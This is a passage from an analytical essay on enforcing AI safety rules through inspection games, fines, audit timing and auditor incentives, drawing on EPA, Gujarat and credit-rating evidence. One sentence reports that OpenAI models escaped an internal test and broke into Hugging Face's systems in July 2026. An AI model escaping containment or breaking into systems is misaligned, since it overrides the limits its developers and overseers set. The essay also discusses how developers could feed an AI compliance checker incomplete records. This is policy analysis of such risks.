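| EU AI Act, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 6.7% |

Under these assumptions, no inspection rate can deter violations unless the fine exceeds b/d, or $100 million. The European fine exceeds that amount for companies with a turnover above about $3.3 billion. Illinois' yearly audits will in effect raise the inspection rate to 100%, but if an audit finds half of all violations, a developer will still be deterred only if it expects to lose more than $100 million when caught. California's fines could exceed that amount only if the state charged the same shortcut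 as more than a hundred separate violations.

Small fines can deter violations that save a developer little money. If a developer would save $300,000 by not preparing a risk summary, a $1 million fine with a 50% detection rate is enough once the regulator checks 60% of developers. Missing documents are also much easier to detect than poor safety work, so the real detection rate for them may be close to 100%. The American maximums are therefore large enough to get documents filed, but far too small to make a developer delay a valuable release.

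A developer that gets caught may lose much more than the fine. A court order could force it to do the skipped work and give up the $50 million it had gained. Customers might leave, and insurers and investors might ask for better terms. F in the formula should include all these losses. If the fine is $1 million, the court order costs $50 million and lost business costs $60 million, F is $111 million, and an inspection rate of 90% is enough to deter the developer. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. For most companies, these powers would be a bigger threat than the first fine.

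Losing customers is the least certain of these costs. Business customers with their own legal duties might well leave a developer that an authority has caught gaming the rules, but other customers may have as little reason to complain as the buyers of the mis-rated European cars had.

The maximum fine also overstates what developers expect to pay, because authorities settle, reduce fines on appeal or issue warnings instead. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives figures showing that only 1.3% of investigations by European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and the authorities later reduced many of those fines. Some of the other investigations surely involved no violation, so 1.3% is not the chance that a guilty company is fined. But if developers expected only one detected violation in five to bring the full $1.5 billion fine, the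 inspection rate needed in the example would rise from 6.7% to 33%. Chiarini and Marzano reached a similar view from Italy's history with tax evasion. They think tougher sentences deter evasion, provided that punishment is certain and the government can enforce it.

### Where Tsebelis's result breaks down

Tsebelis's claim that penalties do not affect crime provoked a long argument. In *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) wrote that his attack on the use of decision theory had withstood the first round of criticism, though Franckx counts them among the critics of his conclusion about penalties. That conclusion depends on several features of the game, and a regulator may be able to change some of them.

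Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, objected that Tsebelis's result fails when the policy-maker moves first. When both sides move at once, they found that it holds only if the players choose among a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. The example shows why the size of the change matters. If the fine rises from $1 million to $90 million, the developer still skips the work every time. Raising it from $90 million to $110 million cuts the violation rate from 100% to 10%, and any further increase only reduces inspections. For a violation worth $50 million, the American fines are too low to cause this drop in violations. Tsebelis's result does not apply to fines that low, because he assumes that a driver who is sure to meet the police would rather not speed.

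A shopper with only two separate options, buying 50 apples or none, may not respond to a lower price, but someone who can buy single apples would probably take two or three more. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen argue that criminals and police usually choose how much to do, and that penalties then affect crime even if neither side moves first. A developer likewise decides how many engineers work on safety and for how many weeks, so a higher fine can lead it to add a few more weeks of safety work.

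Franckx studied what happens between these cases, when a firm can choose among several levels of effort and the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate. He found that small changes in fines do not change a firm's behaviour, while large ones change which levels of effort it chooses between. Suppose full safety work costs a developer 50, partial work costs 20 and skipping it costs nothing. An inspection costs the regulator 2 and, for simplicity, always reveals how much work the developer did. Finding partial work is worth 10 to the regulator and finding no work is worth 40. The fine for doing no work is 1,000.

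| Fine for partial work | Inspection rate | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 80% do all the work, 20% do part of it |
| 400 | 7.5% | 80% do all the work, 20% do part of it |
| 900 | 5% | 95% do all the work, 5% do none |

Raising the penalty from 300 to 400 reduces inspections, as Tsebelis predicts. Raising it to 900 makes partial compliance unattractive, so developers break the rule less often, but when they do, they do none of the required work. Whether the public gains depends on how much worse it is to do none of the work than to do part of it. If a legislature sets a single flat maximum penalty for every breach, large or small, a developer that has decided to break the rule no longer has a reason to do part of the work.

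The result also assumes that the regulator does not care how large the fine is. Chiarini and Marzano reject this assumption for tax evasion, where the revenue agency collects the fine. In their game, the evasion rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the sum of the tax and fine recovered, so a higher fine does reduce evasion. If the AI regulator in the example kept the $1.5 billion fine, detecting a violation would be worth $1.54 billion to it instead of $40 million, and the violation rate would fall from 10% to about 0.3%. However, an agency funded by fines has a reason to find violations whether or not they matter. The same problem arises with private regulators who earn money by catching developers.

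Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the game's payoffs into their parts and took the values from empirical studies of criminal justice, most of them British. He found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. The working-paper version adds that tougher punishment is a less certain way to reduce offending than prevention, which in his model means rewarding people who keep the law. These payoffs describe ordinary offenders and courts, so they are weak evidence about a few very large companies.

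### Fines in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009) notes in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that many field studies have failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime. Tsebelis's theory would explain this, but so would offenders' knowing little about the penalties. An experiment can separate the two explanations, because the experimenter tells everyone the penalties and counts the inspections.

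In *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut 2006), 196 students at the University of Leipzig earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds of a theft game. Half were players, who could take 10 points from another player. The thief kept only 5 of them, so theft made the group poorer. The other half were controllers, who could pay 5 points to see what one player had done and received 10 for catching a thief. A caught thief lost 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. Some groups started with the low punishment and others with the high one.

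The students did not behave as the formulas predict. The formulas give a theft rate of 5/10, or 50%, under both punishments, and have controllers inspecting at a rate of 5/6, or about 80%, under the low punishment and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one.

| | Predicted effect of the high punishment | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | No change | Down 21 percentage points |
| Inspections | Down about 60 percentage points | Down 15 percentage points |

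The inspectors in Rauhut's experiment did inspect less when the punishment was high, as Tsebelis predicted. But compared with a calculating inspector, they inspected too little when the punishment was low and too much when it was high. The players responded to these inspection rates, so they stole less when the punishment was high. In groups that began with the low punishment, theft rose over the rounds, so 15 rounds per punishment may have been too few to reach an equilibrium.

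Students playing for about €5 are a poor model of a developer's legal department, which can calculate what an offence is worth, but they may be a better model of inspectors. Agency staff have routines, yearly plans and professional pride, and they are unlikely to cut inspections by three quarters because the legislature has raised the fine. If so, higher fines would deter more in practice than in theory, at least until a budget review, which might lead to fewer inspections. Rauhut concluded that strong incentives for inspectors would be the more efficient policy, and he studied those incentives in later experiments, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015).

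The economist Daniele Nosenzo and his co-authors studied a similar game in which an employee could work or shirk and an employer could pay to inspect. The employer could also punish or reward the employee after seeing the results. Punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection. When employers could use them without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers who had both options relied mainly on rewards. The same employer and employee met repeatedly, so both had a reputation to protect. An AI regulator could similarly reward a clean inspection with a faster review of the next model, although it could hardly give such rewards without inspecting.

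### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

The objection about who moves first is the most useful one for a regulator, because the regulator can act on it. In the example, skipping the work isn't worthwhile for a developer if the inspection rate is above 6.7%. If the regulator commits to inspecting 7% of releases, the expected penalty is 0.07 × $750 million = $52.5 million, and the developer does the work. Without a commitment, the regulator makes about 7 inspections per 100 releases, and developers skip the work 10 times. At 100 releases a year, inspectors catch one of those cases about every three years. With the commitment, the regulator also makes 7 inspections per 100 releases, at a cost of $14 million, and no developer skips the work. A higher fine also helps once the regulator can commit, because it can then commit to fewer inspections.

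In practice, the regulator would need a wider margin because it does not know how much each developer could gain. If the company with the most to gain could make $80 million, deterring it would require an inspection rate of 10.7%, so an announced rate of 7% would be too low. A 15% rate would cost $30 million per 100 releases and deter developers that could gain up to $112 million.

As the test-preparation example showed, announcing an inspection rate works only if something stops the regulator from skipping inspections to save money when they keep finding nothing. The legislature can write a minimum number of inspections into the statute and fund them with money that the agency cannot spend on anything else. The agency can choose which releases to inspect by public lottery, so that nobody can quietly skip the draw, and then publish the date and result of each inspection. It can also pay for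 inspections in advance under a multi-year contract, so that cancelling them saves little. Each of these measures makes it harder to correct a rate that turns out to be too high, so the law could let the agency change the rate, but only from the following year.

Counting detected violations does not work as a check on inspectors. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent catches. If inspections detect half of violations, an agency that inspects 5 of 100 releases when 80% of developers violate the rules will find two violations on average. So will an agency that inspects 40 releases when 10% of developers violate them. An authority that cannot tell such cases apart can get only the lower level of monitoring, unless the agent cares strongly about the problem itself. A higher punishment can then reduce deterrence,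 because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can induce. Legislatures therefore have a reason to ask for the number of completed inspections as well as the number of violations found.

Low inspection rates also work poorly when there are very few frontier developers. If together they make 20 major releases a year, a 7% rate means 1.4 inspections a year. Inspecting all 20 would cost $40 million, which is little compared with the gains at stake, and would remove the random selection that someone could manipulate. But even then, to deter violations, the developer would have to lose more than $100 million when caught, or the regulator would have to find much more than half of the violations.

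### Disclosed audits of machine unlearning

Lin and colleagues apply the inspection game to AI developers' duty to delete personal data. European and Chinese law gives people a right to have their data deleted, but a model trained on the data keeps traces of it after the developer deletes the files. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a finished model. Thorough unlearning makes the model perform worse, and outsiders cannot easily see whether the developer has done it.

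In their model, the developer chooses ε, which sets how much of the deleted data's influence may remain. An ε of 0 means complete removal, and a higher ε means weaker unlearning and a better model. The auditor, here a public data protection authority, chooses the number of tests, m. Each test misses the remaining influence with probability e^(−ε), and the developer fails if any test detects it, so the detection rate is 1 − e^(−mε).

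| | One test | Three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete unlearning (ε = 0.1) | 10% | 26% |
| Weak unlearning (ε = 1) | 63% | 95% |

A developer that fails pays a fine and has to unlearn the data properly. The authority values low ε and fine income minus the cost of testing. Lin and colleagues compare two versions of the game. In the undisclosed version, the two sides choose at the same time, as when inspectors arrive unannounced. In the disclosed version, the authority announces the number of tests before the developer decides how thoroughly to unlearn.

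The authority always does better when it tells the developer exactly how much testing to expect, because it gains the advantage of moving first. In the simulations, disclosure raised the authority's payoff by up to 563% and the developer's by up to 41%. Lin and colleagues also report a gain of up to 2,549%, but that is relative to an authority that ignores how the developer reacts to its audits.

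The authority's payoff can rise even when unlearning gets worse. If the authority gives enough weight to fine income relative to compliance, it announces fewer tests than it would have carried out in secret. The developer then unlearns less thoroughly, and the authority saves on tests and collects more in fines. In the simpler game above, the regulator used its commitment to get full compliance because it gained nothing from violations it could have prevented. A legislature should therefore decide whether an authority may keep the fines before giving it the power to commit to an inspection rate.

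In the simulations, raising the fine made unlearning much more thorough at first, but had hardly any further effect once the fine passed about twice the cost of a single test. Developers in this model choose from a continuous range of effort and the authority profits from the fine, so neither condition behind Tsebelis's result on penalties holds. Counterintuitively, when fines are high and people request the deletion of a large share of the data, the authority can test less as requests increase. This is because unlearning then reduces the model's performance more, so the developer unlearns less thoroughly, and poor unlearning is easier to detect.

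Lin and colleagues ran a small experiment, training a model with 7,850 parameters to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 examples, and used it to estimate how unlearning affects performance. They modelled the developer and the authority only with equations, and assumed that each test is independent of the others. Repeated tests of one large language model would probably tend to miss the same things, so ten tests could add much less than the formula implies. They also compared their results with practice in Europe, where some authorities have increased audits as deletion requests rose, and in China, where new rules require less frequent audits. The pattern fits the model, but the two regions differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

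## Scheduling repeated audits and responding to past conduct

A regulator that has set an inspection rate must still choose which days to inspect. Checking the same company for years gives it time to learn the pattern and behave well only when it expects an inspection. The regulator also learns about the company, and has to decide how much a good or bad record should change the next inspection.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

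American law limits the fine particles in outdoor air, and the EPA uses readings from local monitors to decide whether each county complies. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and it can lose federal highway funding. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a monitoring site cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled daily and $21,000 if it sampled every six days. The EPA let many sites use the cheaper schedule and published each year's sampling dates in advance.

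Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, measured pollution on the other five days of the cycle using satellite readings of particles, taken at about 10:30 each morning around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013. Sampling days on a six-day cycle fall on every day of the week equally often, and the weather does not follow that cycle. A regular difference between sampling days and other days is therefore very likely a response to the sampling schedule.

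Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day. He also studied 490 closures of six-day sites. The gap disappeared afterwards, because pollution rose on the former sampling days and hardly changed on the others. People had apparently been holding pollution down on sampling days without polluting more later to compensate. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when the air had been clean.

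Local governments probably helped, since they risk the penalty and see the monthly readings, which factories usually don't. Many of them issue public appeals to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a sampling day, though the increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 appeals. Large gaps were also more common where many factories made wood products. These factories often run below capacity and can choose their busy days.

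The EPA stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024, after its Office of Inspector General raised concerns. The office's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined data from 2014 to 2020. Pollution near sites that sampled every third day was about 9% higher on unmonitored days. The result for sites that sampled every sixth day was inconclusive. Zou had found almost the reverse, with no significant gap at three-day sites, but he studied earlier years and used a different measure of pollution. The EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support the inspector general's findings, but it did not share those analyses.

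Near air monitors that are scheduled to run every day, pollution was about 4% higher when the monitor was off. A local agency that wants to avoid measuring pollution on a bad day has to schedule maintenance for that day. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, built a statistical test for shutdowns that coincide with expected bad air. The EPA Office of Inspector General did not find any agency misusing maintenance this way, and monitors also break down for innocent reasons.

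### One inspection and two chances

In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied how an arms control inspector should time a few inspections over a larger number of periods when the other side can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended Dresher's work.

In a simple example, a regulator can inspect a developer once during a year divided into two halves, and the developer wants to skip its safety work once. The regulator's payoff is 1 if it detects a violation and -1 if it misses one, and the developer's payoff is the opposite. An inspection always detects a violation that occurs in the same half. The table gives the regulator's payoff from its choice in the first half.

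| | Developer complies in the first half | Developer violates in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects in the first half | −1 | 1 |
| Regulator waits | 0 | −1 |

The −1 in the first cell comes from the second half of the year, when the regulator has already used its only inspection and the developer can safely violate. If the regulator waits and the developer complies, the regulator still has its inspection for the second half, so the developer complies again, which gives 0.

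Suppose the regulator inspects in the first half with probability p. Its average payoff is −p if the developer complies at first, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the developer violates at once. The two payoffs are equal when p is 1/3, and the regulator then loses 1/3 on average whatever the developer does. The developer also violates in the first half with probability 1/3.

If the regulator published the date, it would lose 1 every time, because the developer would violate in the half without the inspection. Keeping the date secret cuts that loss by two thirds without adding inspections.

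With one inspection in twelve months, the same method gives a probability of 1/13 for each month from January to November and 2/13 for December. The higher probability for December makes it riskier for the developer to wait until the inspection is over. But the regulator still loses 11/13 on average, close to the full loss of 1, so secrecy can't make up for having so few inspections.

In von Stengel's version, the developer can violate the rules several times and gain a different amount each time. The regulator's best schedule stays the same if the penalty rises in proportion to the gain. This is useful because a regulator seldom knows which violations it missed in months it did not audit.

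He also considers an inspector for whom even a detected violation is a failure, as in arms control. If the regulator's payoff from detection is -0.5 instead of 1, it loses 2/3 on average in the two-period game. It can halve this loss to 1/3 by publicly committing to the one-third probability, because the developer then complies as long as the inspection remains unused. The regulator should therefore publish the probability of an inspection but keep the date secret. A public lottery helps to prove that an agency has kept its promised inspection rate, but it should take place only after the developer has done or skipped the work. Alternatively, the agency could leave a sealed schedule with a court, to be opened at the end of the year.

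### Five ways to shape a report

A company that reports on itself can also game repeated audits through the figures it sends between them. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a rate in each of twelve rounds, where a higher rate looks better. The simulation is modeled on the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which very large platforms report every six months, so twelve rounds represent six years. The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release.

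The table shows how five reporting tactics fared when the auditor checked every third round.

| Tactic | What the firm reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The figure from two rounds earlier | Detected at the second or third audit on average |
| Drift | The true rate plus 0.05 | Detected at the first audit |
| Cherry-picking | The highest of five estimates | Usually detected at the first audit |
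| Attrition | The true rate plus 0.05, from 100 cases instead of 1,000, whenever the true rate is below 0.40 | Never detected |
| Off-audit drift | The truth in rounds with an audit, and 0.05 too much in the others | Never detected |

Attrition works because of the rule for accepting a report. The auditor allows for random error and accepts a reported rate p, based on n cases, if it differs from the truth by no more than

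tolerance + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a reported rate of 0.5 and zero tolerance, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.098 for 100. A misreport of 0.05 therefore fails with 1,000 cases but passes with 100. A developer could widen the margin the same way by running a safety test on 100 requests instead of 1,000, which would also save money.

Burnat and Davidson tried four policies besides the audit every third round. A single audit in the sixth round caught plain drift late and missed attrition. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed attrition at the first audit, but would also flag a firm that had fewer for honest reasons. Under an escalating policy, the auditor started with two scheduled audits and checked every later round once it saw a gap above 0.04. Compared with an audit every third round, this halved the misreporting that plain drift left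 in unaudited rounds. Against attrition, the auditor escalated but could not call the gap a violation, because the gap stayed within the margin.

The remaining policy, auditing four rounds chosen at random, helped only if the firm did not know which rounds had been drawn. A firm that knew reported honestly in those rounds and was never caught. If the firm knew only how the rounds were chosen, the auditor caught it in all 30 simulated runs, whether it inflated every report or guessed the schedule.

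The benchmark is synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose most of the numbers to trigger the tactics rather than to match real companies, and their simulated firm follows a fixed plan. They don't specify payoffs or solve for an equilibrium, so the results can't show which tactic a firm would prefer or how common each one is.

Frequent checks, however, also expose honest firms to more false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest firm has a 46% chance of at least one in twelve audits. The auditor can correct for this by widening the margin, but then it catches some cheats later. Under the schedule in the table, the correction delayed the detection of cherry-picking by one and a half rounds on average.

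### Sorting firms by their record

*Regulatory dealing* describes what puzzled economists about American environmental enforcement in the 1980s. Firms complied much of the time, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation, using a model in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record. The regulator inspects the first group rarely and the second often, with heavier fines for the second. If it catches a firm in the first group breaking the rules, it moves the firm to the second, and the firm can return by complying.

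Suppose that compliance costs a firm $10 million a year and the fine for a violation is $3 million. If the regulator treated every year separately, the firm would never comply, even if it were inspected every year. Suppose instead that the regulator inspects a fifth of the lenient group each year and moves violators to the strict group without fining them. It inspects every firm in the strict group each year, fines violators, and returns those that comply to the lenient group. Assume also that inspections always find violations and that the firm gives each year's costs 90% of the weight it gives the previous year's.

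A firm in the strict group that always violates pays 3 a year in fines, which adds up to 30 with later years discounted. If it complies, it pays 10 and returns to the lenient group, where it can violate for five years on average before the regulator catches it again. Following this plan costs 23.7 in total, so the firm complies to get out of the strict group, even though the fine of 3 alone wouldn't be enough to make it spend 10 on compliance.

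But the firm complies in only one year out of six. The regulator can get more compliance by releasing firms less readily, though this weakens the reward for complying and so requires a higher fine.

| Chance of release after a year of compliance | Smallest fine that works ($ million) | Share of years in which the firm complies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 17% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 44% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 67% |

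The regulator also has to know roughly what compliance costs. With immediate release, the smallest effective fine is about 24% of that cost. A $3 million fine works on the firm in the example, but a firm with costs of $15 million would violate in both groups. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results don't necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs, as is the case with AI developers. Compliance may also change less than Harrington's model predicts, as it did when Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two such groups.

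A state with a maximum fine of $1 million could use this scheme to get some compliance with duties that cost up to about $4.2 million a year, instead of $1 million. A long delay to a major release would still cost far more. The firm also violates the rules in every year it spends in the lenient group, which is tolerable for a little extra smoke but not for a model that could help someone make a weapon. An AI regulator would do better to set a minimum inspection rate for every firm and inspect those with bad records more often, without reducing inspections for those with good records. A clean record on last year's models is also weak evidence about this year's.

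*Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some areas in exchange for compliance in others. An AI regulator might overlook a late filing from a developer that is improving its protection against theft. The public would struggle to tell such a bargain from weak enforcement.

### Cooperating first

John Scholz, a political scientist, argued in the 1980s that regulators and firms are often in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single year, the firm gains by evading the rules and the agency gains by enforcing them to the letter. Over many years, both do better if the firm complies in good faith and the agency overlooks technical breaches. Scholz recommended that the agency cooperate at first, enforce the rules strictly against a firm that evades them, and forgive the firm when it returns to compliance.

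In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed this into a pyramid of measures. Most cases stay at the bottom, with advice and persuasion. If a firm doesn't respond, the agency moves up to warnings, fines and finally revoking its licence. They thought a credible threat at the top makes persuasion at the bottom work. Starting with punishment would be expensive, and could turn firms that meant to comply into opponents who do only what the rules literally require.

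This approach suits AI in one respect, since a developer can easily breach a new and vaguely worded rule by mistake. Whether a developer can exploit the approach depends on how much it gains by evading, how likely the regulator is to notice, and how much the tougher treatment costs it. Suppose good-faith compliance costs a developer $10 million a year and evasion costs $2 million, so evading saves $8 million. The regulator detects half of all evasions and responds with strict supervision, which costs the developer an extra $6 million a year. Each year of strict supervision then costs an evader $3 million on average, so to make evasion unprofitable, the regulator would have to stay strict for at least three years before forgiving. If evasion instead earned the developer $50 million by bringing a release forward, the strict supervision would have to last 17 years, which is longer than most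 AI companies have existed.

Leniency therefore works for recurring duties where the stakes are modest and breaches are visible. A developer can exploit it when it has one very valuable release, expects to run out of money or be bought, or knows that the regulator can't see the breach. A developer can also exploit it when the regulator lacks the harshest sanction, at the top of the enforcement pyramid. The American state laws, for example, give the regulator no licence to take away. A state regulator could still begin with persuasion, but developers would know that it could do little if persuasion failed.

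### Auditing a product that keeps changing

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but developers may replace an audited model within the year. If a developer updates its model every month and the auditor examines the March version, customers will use eleven other versions before the next audit. If each update has a 5% chance of seriously weakening a safeguard, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the eleven will do so. A developer that knows the audit date could also hold back a risky update until April.

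AI regulators have one advantage over the EPA, which can't go back and sample the air from a past date. A developer can keep a copy of every model version, its filters and its test records. After the year ends, the auditor could pick several dates at random and examine what the developer was running on each. The developer would have to comply all year, because it would never know during the year that an inspection was over.

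In the two-period game, a draw at the end of the year would catch the violation half the time. The developer would be equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, for an average of 0, the same as it gets by complying. Any heavier penalty would make compliance the better choice, and the regulator would still need only one inspection. However, a late audit can't stop the harm from a violation it fails to deter. It also depends on complete records, so the developer should have to file a digital fingerprint of each version with the regulator on the day it goes into use. An auditor could then tell whether someone had altered the stored copy.

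Audits tied to release dates miss the period before release, when staff may already be using a model to write code or run experiments. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 escaped from an internal test, so a check at release can come too late. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but developers write these summaries themselves.

A regulator could tie the first check to an event that is hard to postpone, such as the first day more than a handful of employees can use the model. After that, it could check the model on randomly chosen dates until release. If the first check were instead due when the developer declared the model "finished", the developer could delay it by continuing to call the model unfinished.

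### Letting AI do the checking

More frequent checks would solve many of these problems if they cost little. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI systems will do much of the compliance work. They could search other models for weaknesses, run safety tests, monitor for incidents and write the required reports. The paper suggests that some rules should take effect only once a good enough tool exists. In its example, a rule would take effect only after an official found that a tool could determine whether the rule covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each and a price of no more than $10,000 per evaluation. The paper acknowledges that the danger might arise before such a tool exists.

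The paper calls its claim "fairly modest", and the claim is plausible for work done on a computer. It excludes tasks that need human judgement or physical presence, and waiting periods set by law, which software cannot shorten. It is also sceptical of the sales claims of today's compliance companies, and does not measure how much current tools reduce the cost of complying with AI safety rules. The EPA's monitors suggest that each check may cost less when checks are frequent, since sampling six times as often only doubled the cost of a site. Similarly, an auditor would pay the large expense of secure access to a developer's systems only once, however many checks follow.

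Low error rates are less reassuring when the tool runs often. A daily check with a 1% false alarm rate would raise three or four false alarms a year for every safe model, and somebody would have to investigate each one. A developer with its own copy of the tool could also keep testing versions of a dangerous model until one passed by luck, so the regulator would still need some tests that the developer can't access.

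Continuous checking leaves no unmonitored days, but the company still has some control over what the monitor records. In 2017 Texas gave a company air quality readings every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor, according to a media report cited by the EPA Office of Inspector General. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access and withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation. An AI developer could likewise send the checking tool incomplete records or route risky work through systems the tool does not cover.

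*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* would deny legal protection to firms that mislead an approved compliance tool, but this only works if someone discovers the deception. The paper also suggests that firms using such a tool properly might face fewer inspections. Cheap software could reasonably replace much of the routine checking of documents and test results. The savings would be better spent on unannounced human inspections that compare what the tool received with what the developer was running.

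## Choosing who audits and who pays them

The public learns little from even a well-timed audit if the auditor wants to please the company it is checking. In most industries the company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no market that worked otherwise when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). An auditor is therefore more likely to lose a client by reporting a problem than by missing one.

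### Shopping for an opinion

Published audits can be biased even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a law requires developers to publish an auditor's opinion on their safeguards, but lets them consult several auditors and publish whichever opinion they like. Three developers in ten have inadequate safeguards. Auditing safeguards is difficult, so even honest auditors pass 20% of inadequate safeguards and 90% of adequate ones. Each developer stops consulting auditors as soon as one passes its safeguards.

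| Opinions a developer can seek | Inadequate safeguards that get a pass | Adequate safeguards that get a pass | Share of published passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 17% |
| 5 | 67% | Nearly 100% | 22% |

With enough opinions, every developer gets a pass, so 30% of the passes are wrong and a pass gives the reader no information. The table assumes that auditors make mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same faults, the developer gains less from choosing among them, just as it gains less from choosing among similar versions of a model.

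Over several years, developers also learn which auditors are lenient and give them more of the work, so the average audit opinion becomes more favourable even though no auditor has become more lenient. A regulator could require developers to register each audit engagement in advance, like each test attempt, or it could choose the auditor itself.

### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Before 2008, banks packaged home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to rate how safe the securities were. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received the top rating that year, 83% were eventually downgraded. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, but also flawed computer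 models, the agencies' pursuit of market share and weak public oversight.

Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, provide more direct evidence that payment matters. They compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, got rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency would then earn something even if the bank disliked its rating, although the bank could still go elsewhere next time.

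The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator letting a company's own employees check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of the aircraft's design on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA had delegated too much and that these employees had conflicts of interest. Some of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when new flight control software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure. The committee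 also criticised Boeing for withholding information and FAA managers for overruling their own experts, so independent inspectors alone might not have prevented the crashes.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all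 the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample consisted of all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
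2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a typical audit and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

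Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

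The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were less likely to report compliance at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Part of this gap is due to a few very high readings at old-system plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

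The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases where pollution was below 1.5 times the limit. Truthful audits gave plants a reason to clean up only when the board was likely to act on the results. An AI developer facing a maximum fine of $1 million might not change much after an honest audit either.

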